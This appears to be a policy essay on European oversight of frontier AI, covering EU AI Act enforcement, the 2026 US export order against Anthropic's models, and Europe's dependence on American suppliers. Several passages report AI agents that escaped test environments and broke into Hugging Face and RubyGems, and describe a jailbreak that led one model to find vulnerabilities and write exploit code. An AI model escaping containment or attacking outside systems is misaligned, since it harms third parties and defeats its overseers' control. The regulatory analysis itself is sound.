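The philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom explains why this should bother even people who agree with Anthropic's decision. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argued that people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind at any time. To be free, people need enough control over the powerful not to depend on their goodwill. On this view, unaccountable power over an important technology is wrong even when whoever holds it uses it well.

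Marciniak makes a related argument based on human rights. A company exercises a kind of "private governance" when its terms and technical choices determine what people can do and those people cannot negotiate. The danger to rights is greatest when the service is important, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and those decisions cannot be effectively reviewed. The Lisbon resident whose planning application a model misread could face all four conditions.

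EU law protects such a resident more fully against the ministry than against the model's developer. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds EU institutions, and national authorities when they apply EU law. It does not turn every decision by a private company into a breach, so people challenging companies have to rely on more specific laws, such as data protection, consumer and labour law. Marciniak also distinguishes a risk to rights from a violation that a court could establish. Concentration makes violations more likely and harder to remedy, but a company does not violate rights merely by being large.

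The opposing argument is that these companies are already accountable. They have to obey the law and compete for customers, and several of their decisions have been challenged in court. Pettit's comparison with a master also fits poorly when a customer can cancel a subscription and use a competitor. This is a good answer for many users, but it offers little protection to people who are not customers. Hugging Face could not protect itself by cancelling a subscription, and a lawsuit after the event would not have kept the agents out. The same applies to anyone harmed by a cyberattack or a biological weapon that a model helped to make.

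Concentration can make supervision far easier than it would be if hundreds of organisations could build frontier models. Belfield points out that regulators could focus on the five to ten largest companies, because frontier training needs huge, visible data centres and scarce chips. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive goods under nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which Belfield describes as an emerging standard, would cover Grok 4, whose training run used five times that many, but not SK Telecom's model, which used a fiftieth of that number.

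This is a strong argument against simply increasing the number of frontier developers. However, it shows only that supervision is feasible, and somebody still has to do it. The work has also grown since 2024, when Belfield expected each company to do one or two frontier training runs a year. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 in September. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) worked mainly from information that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and had ten business days of API access for its own tests. Anthropic could then review and edit the summary.

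A state monopoly could be worse than the present arrangement. Governments can already tax, imprison and wage war, and a government that also owned the only frontier model would have no supplier that could refuse it. If the Department of War had built Claude itself, the argument about surveillance might have taken place in a classified meeting, if at all. Belfield prefers a joint project between the United States and its allies to one led by a single state or by large companies, arguing that it could be more legitimate, safer and less open to misuse. Sharing control among governments would help, but a single project would still leave the world with one developer, and the allies might struggle to overrule the country with most of the chips.

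Publicly governed models would give Europeans an alternative to private ones, though they would need independent oversight too. For private models, a regulator that can delay a release but does not own the model would avoid the worst dangers of both company control and state ownership. It would need to see the evidence that companies now redact, and to employ enough people who understand it. Tran notes that regulators often have strong legal powers but too few qualified staff, and an AI regulator would be hiring from the same small group of experts as the companies it supervises.

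## How far European law reaches foreign developers

The European Commission's AI Office comes closest to being such a regulator. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from foreign developers, fine them, examine their models and take those models off the European market. By early December it had publicly used only its power to demand documents. Its authority is least certain in its most important inquiry, which concerns models that escaped during testing.

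### What a foreign developer has to do

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company has its headquarters. Selling access through an API counts as offering the model. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

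A developer of such a model must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, give information about the model to companies that build products on it, have a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties, unless the model poses a "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm across the EU.

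The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, including with deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce its systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will, so the notice can arrive before training ends. Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, for example after an alert from its panel of scientific advisers.

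At the chip speeds and prices used earlier, a training run at the threshold of 10²⁵ operations takes about 4.6 million chip-hours and costs around $9 million. Grok 4 took fifty times the threshold number of operations, and SK Telecom's model took a fifth of it. Mistral Large 4, which uses 49 billion weights for each token, would cross the threshold after about 34 trillion training tokens. Only a handful of models had crossed it when lawmakers agreed on the figure in December 2023. The threshold is now far below the computation used to train frontier models, so it also covers companies that are far behind the leaders.

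These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance. In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, until December 2027. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, it postponed the rules until August 2028. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out during the negotiations that this delay did not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

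The amendments also extend the AI Office's exclusive authority over products that companies build on their own models. According to the recitals of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), this authority now covers products built on a model from another company in the same corporate group. With some exceptions, the AI Office in Brussels therefore supervises both ChatGPT and the model behind it, so OpenAI does not have to deal with 27 national regulators.

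A Code of Practice turns the duties into detailed commitments. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter applies to those with systemic risk. Companies that sign the safety and security chapter promise, among other things, to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved.

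The Commission's first list of signatories to the code of practice, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese developer was on the list. Signing is voluntary, and the Omnibus recitals state that codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a signatory complies with the law. Meta and the Chinese developers have the same legal duties as the signatories but must show compliance another way.

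### From a letter to a recall

The AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", informal exchanges in which it asks a developer to explain or improve its practices. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, formal powers are for cases where these talks fall short.

| Power | What it allows | Public use by early December 2026 |
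|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Demand documents and answers | General questions in August, questions about escaped agents in October |
| Evaluation | Test the model, or have independent experts do so | None announced |
| Corrective measure | Require the developer to comply or to reduce a serious risk | None announced |
| Fine | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None, though proceedings are reportedly in preparation |
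| Restriction | Require the developer to limit, withdraw or recall the model in the EU | None announced |

The steps need not come in this order. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes that refusing a request for information can by itself lead to a fine.

If the AI Office is unhappy with OpenAI's answers about the agents that broke into Hugging Face, it can adopt a decision demanding access to the model. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets it ask for the weights, the source code and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running. It can demand every level of access that the company's employees have, and more, and can make the company switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. Academic researchers and METR have no such rights.

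If the tests raised serious concerns, the AI Office could require better safeguards, perhaps stricter isolation of test environments. OpenAI could offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Before imposing a fine, the Commission would have to open proceedings, send OpenAI its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. OpenAI could also ask to see the evidence, though only outside lawyers and experts could view some of it. The Commission has five years after the conduct to impose a fine, with extensions if it is actively investigating. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel the fine or change its size.

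Such a case could outlast several generations of models, but the Commission can keep a model off the European market before it opens proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious harm and a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the law.

The maximum fine is large, but a frontier developer could afford it. For a company with a turnover of $30 billion, the annual rate Anthropic had reached by the end of March 2026, it would be $900 million. Anthropic spent that much on compute and infrastructure about every eight days in the third quarter. A fine would still hurt a company that was losing money, and publicity about the violation might hurt it more.

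### What the AI Office has done

On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) links to a report that the requests went to more than 30 providers. The Commission did not name them. The requests left out some developers with which the Commission had already held close talks, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

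OpenAI and Anthropic then had to answer questions about the summer's incidents. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, cites a Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents that the AI Office judged insufficient. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations in the EU. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

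This is fairly quick for a regulator that had held its powers for four months, but slow compared with the companies. In the same period, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

The office has few people for the job. Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe in June that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, little more than one for each company that received a request in August. According to Lawfare, the think tank Pour Demain found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The Omnibus recitals call on the Commission to provide enough permanent technical experts but do not give a number.

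Outside experts make up for part of this shortage. The Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts in June, and on 9 October the panel held a special meeting on models that had escaped their developers' control. 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* reports that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, was appointed lead scientific adviser. The AI Office can also hire independent evaluators, but it must consider any contract they have had with a developer in the previous twelve months. This precaution is sensible, but it could count against some of the people who know these models best.

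The AI Office can make good use of its broad rights of access only if it knows where to look, and it often depends on developers to tell it. According to Soares, OpenAI failed to submit a required report about an incident in May, in which its models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing software. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post. The AI Office has since opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which it may need because an employee can report an incident before outsiders know it happened.

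### Models that never reach the market

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The escaped agents were being tested, so OpenAI and Anthropic may be able to argue that the Act does not cover what happened. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, but that exception seems not to apply here, even though the tests ended on someone else's servers. The Act's definition describes deliberate testing outside a laboratory to gather data, and neither company meant to test its agents on real victims.

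The Commission told Soares that the duties for advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replies that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product goes on the market. He sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

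The Commission's argument is strongest when the escaped model was an earlier version of one that the company sells in Europe. A developer that has to assess the risks of the model it sells can hardly ignore that an earlier version broke into another company. The argument is much weaker for a model that the company never intends to sell, because the Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market. A recital also excludes models used only for internal processes, provided these processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

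It is unclear whether the exclusion covers Anthropic's "Model 2", which the company was using only internally in the summer. A lawyer could call the model essential to a product if it helps write the next version of Claude, but the exclusion seems to fit if it only runs experiments. No court has ruled on the question, which matters more as developers use their strongest models internally for longer. A short amendment could settle it by applying the safety duties to any model above the threshold whose developer sells other models in the EU.

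Even then, the strongest sanction, withdrawing a model from the European market, would not work well. It has no effect on a model that was never offered there. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, also told Soares that a company can shut down the model and say it now uses a different one. Pandit suggests clarifying which safeguards regulators can require, such as cutting models off from the internet until the developer has fixed the problem. This would address the cause of the incidents, but EU officials would have trouble checking what happens on servers in the United States.

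### Releases that arrive late or not at all

A developer can also avoid EU law by keeping a model out of the EU. Google launched Bard, the chatbot that became Gemini, in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but did not bring it to the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection authority had asked for more information. In July 2024, Meta announced that it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment.

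Both delays had more to do with data protection than with the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models did not yet apply. They are weak evidence that regulation does lasting harm to access, because Bard arrived four months late with some new privacy features, and Europeans who wanted a multimodal model could use others. The harm would be greater if the only model able to do a certain task were not released in Europe, or if European companies had to defend themselves against attackers who already had it.

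Keeping a model out of Europe protects Europeans from some of its risks, such as bad advice from a chatbot, but not from cyberattacks launched with it from elsewhere. Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos, according to Pisonero Hernández. Such access lets European authorities prepare for a model that their citizens cannot buy, but it depends on the developer's goodwill where the Act does not apply. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September the Commission declined to comment on which versions of the developers' models were available in the EU.

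### Whether the EU can afford to enforce its law

The EU has about 450 million inhabitants, and supporters of strict enforcement argue that no developer would give up so large a market to avoid some paperwork. A case from Italy, a much smaller market, supports this argument. On 31 March 2023, the Italian data protection authority announced that it had ordered OpenAI, the leading developer, to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country and restored it four weeks later, after adding an age check, clearer privacy information and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data in training.

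But ChatGPT was then only four months old, and few Italian workplaces depended on it, so the order caused little disruption. If the AI Office banned a leading model today, the ban would interrupt work in ministries, hospitals and factories across Europe, and the developer would know this when deciding whether to comply.

Europe depends on American chips as well as American models. *Beware of Geeks Bearing Gifts* (Moës, Lorente and colleagues, 2026) puts American AI supercomputing capacity at about sixteen times the EU's. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered unfair to American companies. A chip embargo would hurt European AI developers more than a fine of 3% of turnover would hurt OpenAI.

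The clearest example of such pressure affecting enforcement is a competition case. The Commission planned to fine Google on 1 September 2025 over its advertising business. Reuters reported that the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, held up the decision while Europe waited for the United States to cut tariffs on its cars. The Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine on 5 September, and Trump threatened a trade investigation in response. Concern about trade therefore delayed the fine but did not prevent it, and outsiders cannot tell whether it made the fine smaller.

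A second case suggests that the Commission can withstand considerable pressure. In December 2025, it fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The US trade representative responded to European digital rules by naming European companies that could face fees or restrictions, including Mistral. The State Department then barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the United States. The Commission nevertheless opened another investigation of X in January 2026, over sexualised images made with Grok, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines under the AI Act could revive the conflict, according to Pixel Magazine's *UE prepara processos contra OpenAI e Anthropic por fugas de agentes* (2026).

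These cases involve privacy, advertising and social media, and nobody has yet tested either claim with a frontier model under the AI Act. They suggest that the EU can credibly ask questions, demand changes and impose fines, because none of these measures cuts Europeans off from the model. A ban is a much less credible threat, especially as Europe comes to rely more on a model. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, reminded developers on 11 September that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. That threat would be more credible if European users had alternatives.

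### Von der Leyen's call to pace frontier models

In her State of the Union address on 16 September 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for pacing the development of frontier models. Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reports that she promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, Britain and other like-minded countries. She also said she would bring the leading developers together to discuss how to pace development. Amodei had recently published an essay arguing for a slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had backed the idea.

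Asked about Amodei's proposal, a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Even if it does, those safeguards do not control the pace of AI development. The AI Act does not limit training compute or capability, and it does not require approval before release, so a developer can start selling a model once it has notified the Commission and done its own risk assessment. The AI Office can hold back a particular model if it finds a violation or a serious risk, but only in Europe, and the developer can keep training the next one.

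A new EU law could make approval compulsory, but the original Act took more than three years to pass. A new law would still apply mainly to models that developers want to sell in Europe, so its effect on the pace of AI development elsewhere would depend on how much those developers valued European customers. A cap that the United States also adopted would reach most of the world's frontier training, but the EU cannot make US law.

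The Commission does have some power over the meeting she proposed. The EU treaties prohibit agreements between companies that limit "technical development", and a joint slowdown could fairly be described as one. The Commission enforces this prohibition and can declare, on public interest grounds, that it does not apply to a particular agreement. Such a declaration would remove much of the legal risk in Europe for developers that agreed to slow down. They would still face American antitrust law, and either China's developers would have to join or the others would have to accept that Chinese developers might catch up.

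## How access to a foreign model can be withdrawn

The AI Office can take a frontier model off the European market but has never done so. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep its two newest models away from foreigners, and within hours nobody in Europe or anywhere else could use them. The more widely used of the two was available again within three weeks. The case is the best evidence so far of how Europe could lose access to American AI, and of how limited such a loss can be.

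### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both are the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. On Friday, at 5:21 pm in Washington and 11:21 pm in Brussels, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a licence to supply either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

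Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online.

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter lifting the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations listed in an annex and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number of approved organisations at over 100, all US companies or federal agencies. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned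 worldwide the next day.

| Who could use it | 9–12 June | 12–26 June | 26–30 June | From 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | All customers | Nobody | Nobody | All customers |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Selected partners | Nobody | Approved US organisations | Approved US organisations at first, the EU's cybersecurity agency from September |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | All customers | All customers | All customers | All customers |

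### The dispute over the jailbreak

The government acted because researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor, reported a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. With it, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) gives the government's position as described by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. By Sacks's account, the jailbreak could help someone operate a cyber weapon, and Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that a senior official told Politico that export controls "were a last resort after begging them for hours".

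Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that other companies' models could do the same things. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the company's statement that recalling models for such findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. It later reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

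These tests came from a company with a lot of money at stake. But *The Anthropic episode*, by Christakis, cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later considered the document that raised the alarm misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the same abilities. On the public evidence, Anthropic was probably right about this jailbreak. Officials still had some reason to be nervous, since Anthropic had described Mythos as too dangerous for a broad release. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus remarked that if a company describes its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it.

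To get the controls lifted, Anthropic worked with the US government on a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also stops more harmless coding requests and passes them to Opus 4.8. The company promised the government earlier access to models that matter for national security, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and compute for joint testing. It also began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. European customers regained access to a slightly more restrictive Fable 5, on terms Anthropic had worked out with the US government.

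### How asking a question became an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exporting civilian technology that could harm national security. Most of these controls are published regulations that apply to every company. But the department's Bureau of Industry and Security can send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. Just Security notes that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

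Lutnick relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a military intelligence service in certain countries, such as China or Russia, will obtain an item. Lutnick used them to restrict every foreign person, including those in allied countries, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

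Treating the use of a model as an export was also new. If Anthropic sent a copy of Fable 5's weights to Lisbon, it would clearly be exporting technology. When an official in Lisbon uses the API, the weights stay in Virginia and only text crosses the Atlantic. The bureau had concluded in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export. Rozenshtein adds that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, presumably because its members thought existing law did not cover it.

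Commerce could reply that foreign developers can copy much of the technology through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude compiled programs, even though engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from them. Rozenshtein also considers the theory that some of a model's answers, such as working code for a cyberattack, are themselves controlled technology. This might justify blocking those answers, but it would hardly justify blocking ordinary ones, such as a summary of a planning application.

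Legion LegalTech, an American customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Anthropic negotiated instead of going to court, and doubts about the order's legality did not help its customers while the controls were in force.

The Biden administration had tried a narrower approach in January 2025. Its AI Diffusion Rule required licences for exporting the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. It exempted open-weight models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that the rule also let companies based in the United States and certain allied countries export closed weights to most destinations without a licence. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect.

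The 2025 rule would have controlled where companies could send copies of a model, whereas the June letter controlled who could use one. Under the old rule, the Lisbon ministry could have kept using an API and would have known the threshold in advance. But according to Woodward and Rogoyski, that rule gave preferential treatment to only 18 close allies and capped most other countries' imports of computing power. At least nine of the 27 EU members were therefore left without preferential treatment.

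Export controls on software have failed before. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, but researchers published the methods, programmers shared the code, and the government had largely dropped the restrictions by 2000. A closed model is much easier to control, because users have no copy to share and the government has to deal with only one company.

### What European users lost

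Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop mid-task. They give no figure for the damage, which was probably modest because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and few organisations rebuild an important system in that time. The same order would do far more harm if it applied to a model that hospitals and ministries had used for a year.

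If the Portuguese firm behind the Lisbon ministry's app had set it to use Anthropic's newest model automatically, requests would have begun to fail late on Friday night. The firm could have switched to Opus 4.8 in minutes by changing a model name in its settings. But the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised customers to check first whether promises to their own clients, data rules, validation procedures or industry regulations required a review of the replacement. Testing might take an afternoon for planning summaries but weeks for a hospital.

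Customers usually had no remedy under their contracts, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. They base this on commentary by lawyers and security analysts, not on a survey of contracts, but it is plausible because suppliers rarely accept liability for obeying their own government. A careful buyer could negotiate a refund or a substitute model, but no contract can make Anthropic defy an export control. Even Legion asked the court only to cancel the order and stop its enforcement, which would not have compensated it for the days it had already lost.

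### Who in Europe could use Mythos

Europe's access to Mythos depended on Anthropic's choices as well as Washington's. In April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos so that they can find and fix flaws in important software. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), roughly 50 initial partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws with an early version, Mythos Preview. On 2 June the company announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, and each partner had to meet its security requirements before getting access. Citing the Financial Times, heise online's *Securing Software* lists institutions in Germany and Switzerland among the new partners, as well as NATO and the payment messaging network Swift, both based in Belgium.

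Public authorities had more difficulty getting access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would join the project. The export order came eleven days later. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) describes ENISA as cut off, while some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept Mythos Preview. ENISA seems to have lost promised access rather than a tool it was already using, since Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that it began testing the model only in September. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not receive.

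The export order explains only part of the delay. ENISA and Anthropic had been discussing the terms since late May, and Techzine describes months of wrangling over what the agency would be allowed to do. ENISA is allowed to use the model only for defence.

European organisations outside the project still benefit when a partner finds a flaw in software they use and the maker fixes it, but they have to wait for someone else to look. The European Central Bank called euro-area banks together after learning that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in financial software used across the eurozone, according to The Next Web. A bank that runs its own old software, which no American partner has reason to examine, would have to find the flaws without Mythos, possibly while attackers search for them with a similarly capable model.

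### Chokepoints

In their 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain how states exploit global networks. Networks for payments or data tend to grow around a few hubs, because people want to connect where many others already have. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect") and monitor what passes through it (the "panopticon effect"). Swift is one of their main examples. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained Swift's payment records to trace terrorists' money, and in 2012 Swift disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

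Woodward and Rogoyski argue that frontier AI fits this pattern, and that its hub is a handful of products and the cloud services behind them. They describe the June order as "a chokepoint being closed". Many European politicians saw it the same way. President Macron warned that governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. French politicians from Jordan Bardella on the right to Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the left treated the order as an attack on sovereignty.

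The theory describes the American government's power very well. One letter to one company was enough to withdraw access, and no European authority could have stopped it. It is much less clear that the American government was using this power to coerce anyone abroad, since it demanded nothing from European governments. Christakis points out that officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 for everyone, including Americans. Export control, which restricts only foreigners, was probably the only legal tool they could use immediately. They had no equally clear power to take a model away from Americans. The order also left Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 available, so Europeans lost only what Fable 5 could do better.

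This account of 12 June is persuasive, but it fits the following weeks less well. On 26 June the government let American organisations use Mythos 5 again, while foreign ones had to wait. Americans lost Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from other users. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that the company has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship. If it can sort its customers next time, Americans could keep a model that Europeans lose. Europe should worry more about this than about the eighteen days themselves, because far fewer American voters and companies would press for a quick end to the restrictions.

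There are also early signs of the panopticon effect. On 26 June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". This tells officials who uses the strongest models, which is much less intrusive than reading what those users ask.

Farrell and Newman's theory also suggests that countries will look for ways around a hub that a state has used against them. Within days of the order, the Chinese developer Z.ai, the city of Rio de Janeiro and the Japanese company Sakana promoted models as free from American control, according to Lawfare. Training a competitive model takes longer than that, so the order can have influenced only the timing and the advertising. The announcements show that these developers expected customers to be worried, but not how many customers left.

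### GPS and Galileo

Europe has already built its own version of an American technology because it feared losing access. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. The EU approved its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, in 2002, although most of its members were American allies. Russia revived its system and China built one too. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the possibility of being denied access is enough to make even allies duplicate a technology, because they can never fully trust a promise that access will continue.

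As with GPS, an American president could promise Europe uninterrupted access to frontier models, and the next president could break the promise. Woodward and Rogoyski think the problem is worse for AI because private companies own the models and have obligations to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government. But private ownership also helps. Anthropic wanted its foreign customers back and worked hard to get the order lifted, whereas the US military earned nothing from Europeans who used GPS.

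The comparison with Galileo is a much weaker argument for building a European frontier model. Galileo started its first services in late 2016, fourteen years after the EU approved it, and was still useful because people still needed an accurate position. A frontier model can fall behind within months, so Europe would have to keep paying for new ones. A phone can also use GPS and Galileo together and keep working with little disruption if one fails, while an organisation that changes its AI model has to test its work again. GPS had no good substitute for a long time, whereas anyone who lost Fable 5 could use GPT-5.5 the same evening. For a withdrawal like June's, Europe needs a tested second supplier more than its own frontier model, though a second American supplier would not help if the US government restricted them all.

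### Review before release

On 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, so that officials can check its cyber capabilities and other national security risks. The order states that it does not create a mandatory licence.

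HSF Kramer doubts that developers are really free to refuse, because the Commerce Department can follow up with export controls at the last moment. Anthropic had shown the government its model before release and worked with officials on the risks, but this cooperation did not protect it. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and called this a "short-term step" while the two sides worked out a repeatable process.

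Woodward and Rogoyski mention reports that other leading developers have accepted government approval of the customers for their most advanced systems. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back* calls the result a "de-facto licensing regime", in which officials decide which models the public may use and which only approved users may. This is a fair description of June, but the arrangement lacked most of what a licensing law normally contains, such as published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the Anthropic order and that no such review was required.

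A government should be able to delay a new model for review if it learns that the model can break into the computer systems of hospitals or power grids, and Europeans would benefit from the delay too. They would be worse off if American organisations could use the model during the review to repair their systems while European ones waited, as happened with Mythos 5. In July, Congress and the administration were still considering export controls and licensing requirements for the most powerful models, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. A law with a published threshold would at least let European buyers see which models might be restricted before they built on them.

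## Dependence through cloud contracts, prices and suppliers

A European company can depend heavily on American AI suppliers even if no government interferes. The suppliers set the prices it pays, sell products that compete with its own and sometimes own part of it. The Swedish firm Lovable, for example, is one of Europe's most successful AI companies, yet it buys the most important part of its product from the United States.

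### Where a Lovable customer's money goes

Lovable lets people build a website or an app by describing what they want in a chat. According to Stan's *Lovable* (2026), it had 146 employees and annual revenue of $500 million in June 2026, or about $3.4 million per employee. Constantin (2026) reports in *'Now you can have an agent navigate it'* that revenue had reached $600 million by September and that two-thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, used the product.

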